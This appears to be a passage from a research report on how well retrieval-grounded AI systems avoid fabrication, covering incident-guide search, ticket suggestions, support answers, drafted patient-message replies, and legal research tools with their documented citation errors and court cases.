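Here, I is the incident and T is the guide. The first part is the highest cosine similarity between the incident's vector, e(I), and the vector of any rewritten section, e(n), so a long guide can rank first because of one relevant section. The second part, m, measures how many names the incident and the guide share, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

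In a test with 314 incidents and 112 guides, the right guide came first 54.8% of the time, compared with 46.2% for an ordinary text search. It was among the first five 82.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% for ordinary search, so most of the benefit was in placing the right guide higher in the list. Pan and colleagues recommend showing five guides, since an engineer can dismiss four wrong ones in seconds but may lose minutes following a wrong one.

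The test included only incidents for which an engineer had recorded a guide. It doesn't show what happens when a problem is new and no guide applies, although the formula will still rank a guide first. The test counted only the guide the engineer had used as correct, so a better one would have counted as an error.

### Links to old fixes, including bad ones

Software teams also keep tickets, which record bugs and requests along with the discussion about them. *RAG4Tickets* (Bagar, 2025) describes a system that searches old tickets and the code changes linked to them, then suggests how to resolve a new ticket. Unlike the systems in the Microsoft experiments, it puts links to the old changes next to its suggestion.

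Bagar tested it on a project moving from version 18 to 19 of React, a toolkit for building web pages. The record held 15,000 tickets and 6,500 code changes. Developers in three teams accepted 68% of the suggestions, directly or after light editing, and the average time to resolve a ticket fell from 18.5 hours to 10.2. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in time was due to the system, because developers also get faster as they gain experience with a migration.

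On 500 new tickets, the suggestions scored 84% for factual consistency. Bagar describes this score both as agreement with what the developers did and as agreement with the retrieved text, but a suggestion could easily match one and not the other. Bagar also saw the model go beyond the retrieved evidence in some cases, so the links did not prevent unsupported claims.

Bagar reports that developers trusted the suggestions more when they could see the links and the reasoning, but gives no figures. That trust helps only if the linked fix is good. A link lets a developer open the old change and see its date, what it altered and whether reviewers objected. Experiments covered later in this report test whether readers check.

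Old tickets can contain outdated or poor fixes, and Bagar warns that the system may spread them. A fix that worked in React 18 may be wrong in React 19, even if the ticket describes it accurately. The developer may also have chosen a quick workaround that hid the error without fixing the fault. Checking that the ticket exists, is quoted exactly and supports the system's claim cannot detect either problem.

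Bagar proposes giving recent fixes more weight, filtering out low-quality ones and letting developers vote on suggestions. Favoring recent fixes should reduce outdated advice, but it would also rank old fixes that still work lower. Filtering out poor fixes is harder, because a closed ticket shows only that someone considered the problem solved at the time. Votes have a similar weakness if developers cast them soon after applying a fix, before its flaws appear. A better signal would be whether the same problem came back or someone later reversed the change.

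### Support answers based on articles

Customer support systems often search official articles instead of past cases. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (August 2026), Wang, Tu and colleagues report a very low hallucination rate for a system that searches help articles, learning content and product documentation. They compared it with one ordinary RAG system and two agents that decided when to search.

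| System | Answers with a hallucination | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| First agent | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Second agent | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| LinkedIn's full system | under 0.1% | 87.8% |

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any factual claim that the grader could not attribute to the retrieved articles. A true statement from the model's memory would count as a hallucination if the articles didn't support it, but outdated advice copied from an article would not. The measure doesn't show whether the advice solved the user's problem.

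Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to instructions that tell the model to rely on the retrieved articles rather than its memory. The fall from about 5% to 0.1% is large enough that the instructions probably helped, but the 0.1% figure is less certain than it looks. The test ran 100 support conversations several times each, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. On a separate sample, GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels 87% of the time, so it could have missed far more than one bad answer in a thousand. LinkedIn also uses GPT-4.1 to score and improve the system's prompts, so the full system may be tuned to produce answers that GPT-4.1 accepts.

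The researchers acknowledge that such instructions cannot produce a correct answer when no article contains one. In a two-week trial with real users, the new system resolved 42.7% of product and technical conversations without passing them to a person, up from 33.7% for the old one. This resolution rate is better evidence of usefulness than the hallucination rate, although it may include users who gave up. The trial also changed several parts of the system, so it cannot show whether better use of sources alone produced the gain.

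Airbnb's support system shows that official articles can leave out information needed for support guidance. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system writes guidance for support staff and attaches quotations from internal articles. A program rejects any quotation that doesn't match its article, apart from small differences in punctuation and spacing. In 131 of 132 cases, LLM judges considered the guidance equivalent to an answer that experienced staff had approved, but the quotations contained enough information to work out that guidance in only 110 cases.

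In most of the other 22 cases, the researchers found that the articles lacked a necessary step. Experienced staff knew these steps, such as what to do when a tool fails, but nobody had documented them. A record of past cases might well contain them, because staff would have had to take the same steps to help earlier customers.

In one case, the information given to the model didn't make clear which of two stages the case was at, and the model wrote instructions for the wrong one.

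## Draft replies to patients and the archive of clinicians' past answers

Many clinics let patients ask about symptoms, test results, medicines and appointments by sending messages through a secure website called a patient portal. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that the number of messages patients wrote rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. To help clinicians keep up, some health systems have a language model draft replies, which clinicians edit and send.

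Most trials in working clinics used a tool from Epic, which sells patient-record software. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes how the tool worked at a Dutch hospital in 2024. One model sorted each message into general questions, results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then received a prompt for that category, the message, and facts from the patient's chart, such as allergies, current medicines and future appointments. It did not receive replies to earlier patients. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in such trials used few of the drafts, needed to edit nearly all of them, and did not consistently save time.

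Two research systems do search past replies, one at Stanford to check drafts and one at Dartmouth to write them. Like the code review tools, neither cites the text it retrieves. Citing old replies would raise a privacy problem, because each one is part of another patient's record.

### Checking a draft against past replies

Clinicians who edit drafts are the main safeguard against errors, but they miss many of them. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the drafts containing errors unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built an automatic checker to catch such errors before the clinician sees the draft (*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, 2025).

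The data came from Stanford Health Care and covered October 2024 to January 2025. After cleaning, the dataset contained 220,739 messages in 146,681 threads from 11 specialties. Each thread included the patient's message, the AI draft and the reply the clinician sent.

To check a draft, the system first filters the archive by physician, department and specialty. It then ranks the remaining patient messages by cosine similarity to the new message. The checking model receives up to five of the closest matches with the clinicians' replies, along with the new message, the draft and information from the patient's chart. The model that wrote the draft is not given these past messages and replies. The checker's instructions do not include quoting the old replies or comparing the draft with them directly, so they serve only as background.

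If the checker finds an error, it classifies it using a list of 59 types. Physicians and researchers started the list with 37 types, a language model proposed 13 more after going through 1,000 messages, and a physician reorganized the result into five groups:

- clinical reasoning
- communication quality and readability
- accessibility
- bias and stigmatization
- privacy and security

Some errors are mostly matters of style, such as a message that is too short or lacks empathy. Others could harm a patient, such as using another patient's data, misreading the question, or failing to direct an urgent case to faster care. Another is leaving out the "safety net" instruction, which tells the patient when to seek urgent help. Many of these errors, such as this omission, are not fabrication.

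### How much the past replies helped

Chen and colleagues ran the checker on 1,570 drafts with and without the retrieved pairs. It flagged 1,170 errors in 350 drafts without the pairs and 1,025 errors in 307 drafts with them. A physician labeled the errors in 100 of the drafts to find out which version was more accurate.

| On the 100 drafts the physician labeled | Without past replies | With past replies |
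|---|---|---|
| Errors the checker flagged | 132 | 134 |
| Flagged errors the physician also found | 30 | 59 |
| Physician's errors the checker missed | 72 | 43 |
| Drafts where both gave exactly the same error types | 33 | 50 |

The past replies nearly doubled the number of errors the checker correctly identified and reduced its false alarms from 102 to 75, which raised its F1 score from 0.26 to 0.50. More than half of its flags were still false alarms by the physician's standard, and it missed 42% of the errors the physician found.

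Exact agreement with the physician rose from 33 of the 100 drafts to 50. That is only seven more than a checker that never flagged anything would have achieved, because the physician found no errors in 43 drafts.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one physician is a limitation, since another might have labeled the drafts differently. A possible flaw in the search could matter more, because the test messages came from the same archive that the system searched, and the paper does not mention removing a message's own thread first. If the researchers left it in, the closest match could be the message itself, paired with the reply its clinician sent. A checker in a working clinic would never have that reply, because the clinician would not have written it yet.

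The researchers also used the checker to compare the 132 drafts that clinicians used with the 1,438 they discarded. It flagged 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one, which suggests that clinicians reject many of the bad drafts. Obvious mistakes, such as a wrong name in the greeting, were less common in the used drafts. Missed escalations and missing safety-net instructions were slightly more common, but by about one percentage point or less, which is roughly one of the 132 used drafts.

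### What a past reply can and cannot supply

A clinic's old replies show how the clinic works, including which nurse handles refills, how patients book a scan, and how a particular physician talks to patients. Like Airbnb's support staff, clinic staff know some procedures that nobody has documented, and Chen and colleagues found that their checker did poorly on local procedures. The retrieved replies sometimes contained the right procedure, but the checker did not always detect it.

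Cheng (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarizes a study in which scheduling edits took the most physician time overall because they were so frequent, though messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each. Past replies could save a lot of the time spent on scheduling. They seem better suited to scheduling than to clinical interpretation because a clinic's booking rules apply to many patients, while interpreting a test result depends on the patient.

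An old reply contains nothing about the new patient's medicines, results or history. Suppose a patient writes, "My knee is sore after gardening. Can I take ibuprofen?" The physician checks the chart, sees no reason for concern, and replies that a few days of ibuprofen with food is fine. A month later, another patient sends the physician almost the same message. This patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding.

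As in the pump example, two different cases have matching descriptions. Here the difference is in the patients' charts, so the drafting or checking model might still catch the problem if it also receives the new patient's medication list.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried to account for this in the Dartmouth system's search by comparing each patient's message together with a summary of the chart, including medicines and diagnoses. This should favor patients with similar histories. But one drug is a small part of a long summary, so two patients who differ only in whether they take warfarin could still look very similar.

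Replies also go out of date. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians often pasted stock text, such as an instruction to call a COVID-19 hotline about certain symptoms. The study's archive runs from January 2020 to September 2024, so a search could easily return instructions the clinic has since dropped.

### How far drafts are from real replies

Seegmiller and colleagues used about 146,000 primary care conversations to estimate how much a clinician would have to change a draft. They split the clinician's own reply into sentences and used a language model to look for matching content in the draft. Content counted as a match if the clinician would not have to rewrite it, even if the wording differed. On a small test set, the model made the same decision as human annotators 96% of the time.

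They then calculated a score called edit-F1, which is equivalent to:

edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

Here M is the number of matches, A is the number of sentences the clinician must add, and D is the number they must delete. Suppose a clinician's reply has four sentences and the draft has eight, two of which match sentences in the reply. The clinician would add two sentences and delete six, so the score is 4/(4 + 2 + 6), or 0.33. The researchers interpret the score as the share of editing work that the draft saves.

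The table gives results for two test sets. The first contains 300 replies that clinicians sent through the portal. The second contains 100 partly synthetic messages and the replies a clinician wrote for the study without time pressure. The first three rows are averages for three small open models.

| Draft | Replies sent to patients | Replies written for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, no past replies | 0.10 | 0.16 |
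| With five similar past replies in the prompt | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| After training on 144,000 past conversations | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told what good replies contain | Not tested | 0.26 |
| Another clinician's reply to the same message | Not tested | 0.24 |

Retrieving past replies helped the small models a little. The researchers did not test retrieval with Gemini or the other commercial models, so it is unclear how much retrieval would help a stronger model. All the models in the study are now well behind the best available.

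The low scores are easier to interpret given the last row, where using one clinician's reply as the draft for another's saved only 24% of the editing. In one example, a patient asked for something stronger for seasonal allergies. One clinician asked only which medicines the patient had tried and what had helped before, while another asked six questions and told the patient to call for an appointment. Even a perfect search of the archive would therefore return replies that many clinicians would rewrite. This is a good reason to search the same physician's replies first, as the Stanford system does.

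Past replies also did not fix one of the drafts' main weaknesses, the lack of questions about symptoms. Across the study's three test sets, 36% of clinicians' replies contained such questions, compared with 2% of the small models' drafts without past replies and 1% with them. Giving the models a short list of what good replies may contain raised their share to 26%.

The archive may be part of the reason. Clinicians asked about symptoms in only 5% of the replies they sent through the portal. Nurses did so in 23% of the replies they wrote for another test set, when the researchers asked them what they would include with unlimited time. The nurses' form had a separate box for each kind of content, which probably encouraged questions. Still, the gap suggests that an archive of real replies reflects what busy people had time to write, so a model that imitates it will tend to leave out the same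 things.

Leaving a necessary question out of a reply can matter more than including an incorrect statement. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require a change in diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

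The study did not measure how long editing takes. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth he would guess that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if physicians need to edit less than 30% of it. By the study's measure, even the best model left about three-quarters of the editing to do.

### Searching the patient's own records

Another approach is to search the new patient's records instead of past replies to other patients. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic*, tested this at the Mayo Clinic on 51 messages from radiation oncology patients. They chose messages that called for clinical judgment and left out simple administrative requests.

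They compared Epic's drafts with those of two in-house systems. In both, one model retrieved relevant information from the hospital's main patient records and a radiation treatment database, and a second model, either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the reply. Six clinicians rated the drafts without knowing which system had produced them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 on a five-point quality scale, the GPT-4.1 system's 4.27 and the Gemini system's 4.39. The clinicians judged that about 70% of the in-house drafts needed no editing, compared with about 28% of Epic's.

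These results look far better than Dartmouth's, but the Mayo clinicians judged whether a draft was acceptable, while the Dartmouth score measured its distance from one particular reply. Since two clinicians can answer the same message very differently, an acceptable draft could still score badly on the Dartmouth measure. The Mayo clinicians did not rate the replies staff had actually sent, so the study cannot show how the drafts compared in quality. The clinicians also did not have to send the drafts, and Cao and colleagues warn that checking the facts in a draft takes work even when it needs no editing.

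The in-house systems' advantage may not come entirely from better retrieval, because their prompts also placed fewer restrictions on what the model could write. At least one in-house draft also benefited from information that entered the records after the patient had written. Removing that message and another suspected case changed the average scores by no more than 0.02.

Access to the right patient's records did not prevent every error. One Gemini draft included information about a medicine that was not in the patient's chart, and another told a patient to fast before a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, which the researchers list as an error. In one prostate cancer case, all three systems recommended repeating the PSA test every six months, which was wrong for that patient. The researchers did not count errors systematically, so the study gives no error rate. A program could catch the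 undocumented medicine by comparing the draft with the chart's medication list. Catching the six-month recommendation would be harder, because the right interval depends on the patient's treatment history, disease status and follow-up plan.

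## Legal research tools that cite court decisions

In common-law countries such as the United States, judges decide new disputes partly by following earlier decisions, called precedents. Lawyers look for decisions that favor their client and argue that those decisions govern the new dispute. Several companies sell RAG tools that do part of this work by answering lawyers' questions with citations to court decisions and other legal texts.

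Law is the fullest test of whether citing past human text prevents fabrication. The research systems for code review and patient messages don't cite the old text they retrieve, but legal tools do, because a legal argument is worth little without its sources. A precedent can also oblige a court to rule the same way again, whereas a repair note only shows what a technician once did. Past decisions can also serve as precedents in content moderation, which a later section covers.

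A precedent is binding only if it is still valid, comes from the right court and resembles the new dispute in legally relevant ways. Even then, only its holding, the court's answer to the legal question it had to decide, is binding. The decision also describes the facts, each side's arguments and other cases, so a search can return a passage that matches the query but has no legal force.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point out that similar wording is a poor guide to whether a decision applies, because the governing rule can differ by state and by year. When a special rule conflicts with a general one, the model may follow the general rule, which it saw far more often in training, even when the search has found the special one.

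Legal databases have citators, such as Westlaw's KeyCite and LexisNexis's Shepard's, which track how later courts treated each decision and warn the reader if one of them overruled it. Most other records lack this advantage. For example, a repair note or an old ticket rarely comes with a warning that the fix turned out to be wrong.

### Invented precedents

The best-known AI error in law came from a general chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them $5,000 in 2023, and Fortune (2025) describes the penalty as the first of its kind.

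Many similar cases followed. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. By November 2026, the database listed more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material that AI had fabricated. Most concerned people representing themselves, but more than 800 concerned licensed lawyers.

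These numbers don't show how often any tool fails, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. They probably also overstate the share of errors that are invented cases. A judge or an opposing lawyer can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but they have to read the decision to notice that a brief misreports a real one.

A tool that can cite only decisions in its own database would have prevented the errors in *Mata*. The legal publishers based much of their argument for their own products on this point.

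### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis, one of the two dominant American legal publishers, released its tool Lexis+ AI to US customers in October 2023 and advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations (LawSites, 2023). Jeff Pfeifer, a LexisNexis executive, explained the phrase in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). He said a link means the user can open the cited source. If a citation has no link, the company could not match it to its own data, and the product tells the user so.

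The promise therefore covered whether the source existed, but not whether it supported the answer. LexisNexis said in a blog post that its promise was "not perfection", but a lawyer who read only the advertisement could easily have expected more.

Magesh and colleagues show that a tool can keep the narrow promise of linking to real cases and still give a wrong answer. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The answer cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a working link, but a different judge wrote the opinion and few later decisions had cited it. They think the search retrieved this case because one party was named William Luther. They note that by the same standard, a tool that cited the school segregation case *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would be hallucination-free.

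Other companies made broader claims. Casetext, a legal technology company, said that its product CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and bought Casetext in 2023, said "we avoid [hallucinations]" in its own research tool by relying on Westlaw's content. One of its executives said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The company also told lawyers to check the sources and treat the results as a starting point.

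Most of these claims have since disappeared. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares archived web pages with current ones. LexisNexis changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of its blog post about linked legal citations and removed the opening paragraph, which had repeated the claim. Thomson Reuters now writes about reducing hallucinations and asks users to verify everything. One lawyer had already relied on LexisNexis's claim. He quoted it to a court to explain why he had trusted the tool, and was fined $3,500.

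The new wording is not always narrower. The revised LexisNexis post (2024) describes all linked citations as "verified and reliable", which is a stronger claim than saying that the cases exist.

### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first systematic test of these products in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick the questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 depended on a particular place or time. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake about the law.

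People with legal training scored every answer by hand. They first judged whether it was correct. If it was, they judged whether its citations supported it:

- A **grounded** answer cites valid and relevant sources for its main points.
- An **ungrounded** answer gives no sources for them.
- A **misgrounded** answer cites sources that do not support them or do not apply.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. This category is much wider than fabrication because it includes misapplied sources and misreadings that look like honest mistakes, as well as invented rules. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. A fourth person rescored 48 answers without seeing the first scores and agreed on 85% of them.

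| Result | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (correct and grounded) | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last row only because it so often gave no usable answer. It searches articles by the company's own lawyers rather than court decisions, so it lacked the material for many questions. Excluding incomplete answers, 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and almost half of Ask Practical Law AI's.

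The Westlaw tool's high hallucination rate is partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A single false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated, so longer answers were more likely to be counted. At Lexis+ AI's error rate per word, about 26% of 350-word answers would have counted as hallucinated. By this rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap between the two tools.

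All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered from memory. However, when the researchers counted only direct answers, those from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, so some of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to give answers it would otherwise have avoided, and the products may have differed from it in more than their access to sources.

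The tools did best on questions that contained a mistake. For example, when asked for a case showing that careless government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI replied that carelessness is not enough and cited decisions to that effect.

### How real cases led to wrong answers

Some answers reported the opposite of what a court had decided. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that when a lender takes over the property that secured a fraudulent loan, this does not count as a return of part of the loan money. According to the Westlaw tool, the Court held that it does. Mistakes like this are easy to make from retrieved text, because a decision usually explains the argument it rejects.

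Accurate details can mislead in the same way. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorized camping on state land a crime, and it cited *Byrd v. State*. That decision does describe the law, but the answer left out that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in the same decision. The Westlaw tool reported a company's announcement as a court's ruling. The court had mentioned the company's announcement that it would recognize users' rights to the digital goods they made in the online game Second Life.

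Outdated law caused other errors. Lexis+ AI gave a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, that police may search parts of a car without a warrant when the driver cannot produce identification. It cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overturned that rule. Ask Practical Law AI applied a test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited three articles that discussed the change, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

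The search sometimes returned sources on the wrong subject. Lexis+ AI returned a source on "moral turpitude" when asked about the unrelated "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it returned a case on deadlines in tax court.

The Westlaw tool also described a nonexistent paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The model seems to have taken a statement from a 1996 court decision that the search had returned and credited it to the Rules, a more authoritative source.

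A safeguard in the Westlaw tool may have made errors harder to find. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the statement first, then added citations and left out any case that KeyCite had marked with a red flag. If so, the filter left the overruled rule in the answer without the citation that would have warned the lawyer.

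The researchers also estimated what contributed to each product's hallucinations. A hallucination could have more than one cause, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly about the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
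| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search could therefore have prevented many of Lexis+ AI's errors but far fewer of Westlaw's, which often came from the model misreading relevant text. Stronger models should help most with misreading, but they may also improve search, since finding the right precedent often requires working out the legal issue first. For example, one exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

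### The vendors' replies and newer tests

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company then objected, fairly, that the researchers had tested Ask Practical Law AI on work it was not meant for, and gave them access to the Westlaw tool. That tool gave more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated about twice as often.

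Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests had shown about 90% accuracy. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of typical customer questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the researchers had used types of questions that the tool rarely or never received. LexisNexis said that its own data showed a much lower hallucination rate and it had released a better version in late April, just after the test.

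The two sides' results are compatible because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and they say their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. An accuracy of 90% on ordinary questions would still mean about one answer in ten had a problem, which is far from avoiding hallucinations altogether.

All of these results are out of date. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), LexisNexis introduced its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. Colbert (2026), who heads CoCounsel's litigation products, describes a newer addition, Westlaw Brief Builder, whose AI agents search Westlaw repeatedly as they work on a brief with the lawyer. Repeated searching should reduce the search errors seen in 2024, and newer models should misread fewer decisions.

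It is hard to say how much better the current products are, because recent tests have come mostly from companies that sell them. Thomson Reuters (2026), for example, built CoCoBench, a benchmark in which an agent might be given an antitrust complaint and asked to research the law and write a memo for the client. HalluHard, a benchmark discussed in the next section, reuses some of the Stanford questions to test newer general-purpose models.

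Harvey, a legal AI company, used court decisions from a public archive to test briefs written by current models. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The *Arturo D.* answer contained the same kind of error, so the problem has persisted since the products of 2024. Hicks gives no error rate, so it is unclear whether the problem has become rarer.

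### A trial with law students

The Stanford researchers scored what the tools wrote, but a lawyer's client or judge sees what the lawyer produces with a tool's help. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) studied that assisted work in a randomized trial with upper-level law students. The trial tested two tools. Vincent AI, made by the legal publisher vLex, retrieves legal sources and ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering, had no legal database.

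The 2025 preprint reported 127 students in the trial, while Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the published version. Clio now sells Vincent, but it has no obvious reason to misstate this number.

Each student completed six assignments, such as writing a client email, a legal memo or a contract. According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), a computer sorted the students into three groups, which rotated through the conditions so that everyone did two assignments with each tool and two without AI. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, a month after the students had finished, so the registration protects less against selective reporting than the Stanford one did.

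The table shows the preprint's results, as reported by LawSites (2025) and vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025).

| Outcome | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations found in the students' work | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Quality gain on the four assignments that improved | – | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved on five of the six assignments | – | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |

The 127 students completed about 250 assignments in each condition, and even the work done with o1-preview contained only 11 hallucinations. If the two tools had been equally likely to cause hallucinations, a split at least as uneven as Vincent's 3 to o1-preview's 11 would still occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence that Vincent led to fewer is suggestive but not strong. The difference between three hallucinations with Vincent and four without AI is too small to mean anything, although vLex advertised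 that its tool hallucinated "even less" than law students.

Students working without AI also produced four hallucinations. Because people misreport sources too, a tool that saves time without adding errors is worth having.

The published article reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. The researchers calculated productivity by dividing the quality score by the minutes students reported spending. Finishing in half the time would double productivity even if the work were no better, so these figures mostly reflect speed.

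Most of the quality improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism. Neither tool consistently improved accuracy. Students using o1-preview also produced better legal analysis on three assignments, but students using Vincent did not. Because the tools ran on different models, the trial cannot show how much of either result came from retrieval. The paper on the trial suggested combining retrieval with a reasoning model, as newer legal products do.

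The small number of hallucinations in the students' work is consistent with the Stanford rates of 17% to 33%, because the students could correct the tools' mistakes before handing in their work, and some assignments, such as drafting a non-disclosure agreement, needed little or no case law. The trial shows that people can use an imperfect tool without passing on many of its errors, at least when they know professors will grade the result.

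### United States v. Farris

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit explained how a Kentucky lawyer's brief, drafted with CoCounsel, came to contain false quotations. The opinion is the clearest public account of how such a tool can fail in real use, although its description of the tool relies largely on the lawyer's own explanation.

John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case. The trial judge found that he had played a leadership role, which raised his recommended sentence, and Farris appealed. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload case documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft. He prepared the reply brief the same way.

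The file he submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", which was the first clue. When the judges read the brief, they found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, though the sources themselves were real. The brief attributed one quotation to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the other two to earlier decisions of the same court, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. The judges also searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, which made a mix-up of citations unlikely.

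Two of the invented quotations contained square brackets, which lawyers use to mark small changes to the original words. The brackets made the quotations look carefully copied, although there was no original text.

The brief also misstated the court's decisions in both cases. It cited *Washington* as reversing a longer sentence for a leadership role, but the court had upheld that sentence. In *Anthony*, the court did reverse such a sentence, but because of how the trial judge had counted the people involved, which had nothing to do with Farris's appeal. The brief's invented quotation described a lack of evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had admitted to being a supervisor.

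Howe accepted that AI had generated the three quotations and that he had failed to check the draft properly. The opinion does not identify the documents CoCounsel retrieved. The model may have written about *Washington* and *Anthony* without the text of the decisions, in which case the tool should have retrieved them before citing them. Or it may have had the text and misreported it, in which case the tool needed a check on the model's output.

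The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer prepared new briefs. The judges cited the Stanford study when they warned that even tools from trusted legal publishers can be inaccurate. They also wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve" Howe, because the false quotations and misleading arguments had still reached the court.

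*Mata* and *Farris* involved different kinds of fabrication. In *Mata*, ChatGPT invented whole cases, and anyone who looked them up would have found nothing. In *Farris*, every citation led to a real source, so the brief would have passed a check that the cases existed, and that result might even have reassured a lawyer who was short of time.

### What a citation checker can catch

Free Law Project, the nonprofit where Hicks works, runs a free service that takes a citation and opens the matching case. Developers can use a version that checks all of a brief's citations at once against a collection of more than 18 million citations. The table adds quotations and examples to Hicks's list of common mistakes and what catches them.

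| Mistake | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | The six cases in *Mata* | A citation lookup |
| The quotation is false | The three quotations in *Farris* | A text search of the cited source |
| A court has overruled the case | *Arturo D.* | A citator |
| The holding is wrong | *Washington*, as reported in *Farris* | Reading the case |
| The case decided a different issue | *Anthony*, as used in *Farris* | Reading the case with the new dispute in mind |
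| The argument hurts the client | Giving up a point unnecessarily | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

A text search would have flagged all three quotations in *Farris* within seconds. It would need to allow for brackets and other marked changes, much as Airbnb's quotation check ignores small differences in punctuation. But if a tool responded by deleting the false quotations, the brief would still have misreported both decisions, and a program would have less to check without the quotation marks.

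Citators catch many outdated cases, but lawyers have to look up the right one. In the car search example, Lexis+ AI cited *Lopez*, the decision that overturned the rule from *Arturo D.*, so a lawyer who checked only the cited case could miss the problem. Similarly, an answer about abortion law cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which had a positive symbol in Shepard's, but relied on that case's description of an older decision that the Supreme Court had since overruled. Red flags are also imprecise, because on Westlaw they mean that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the lawyer needs.

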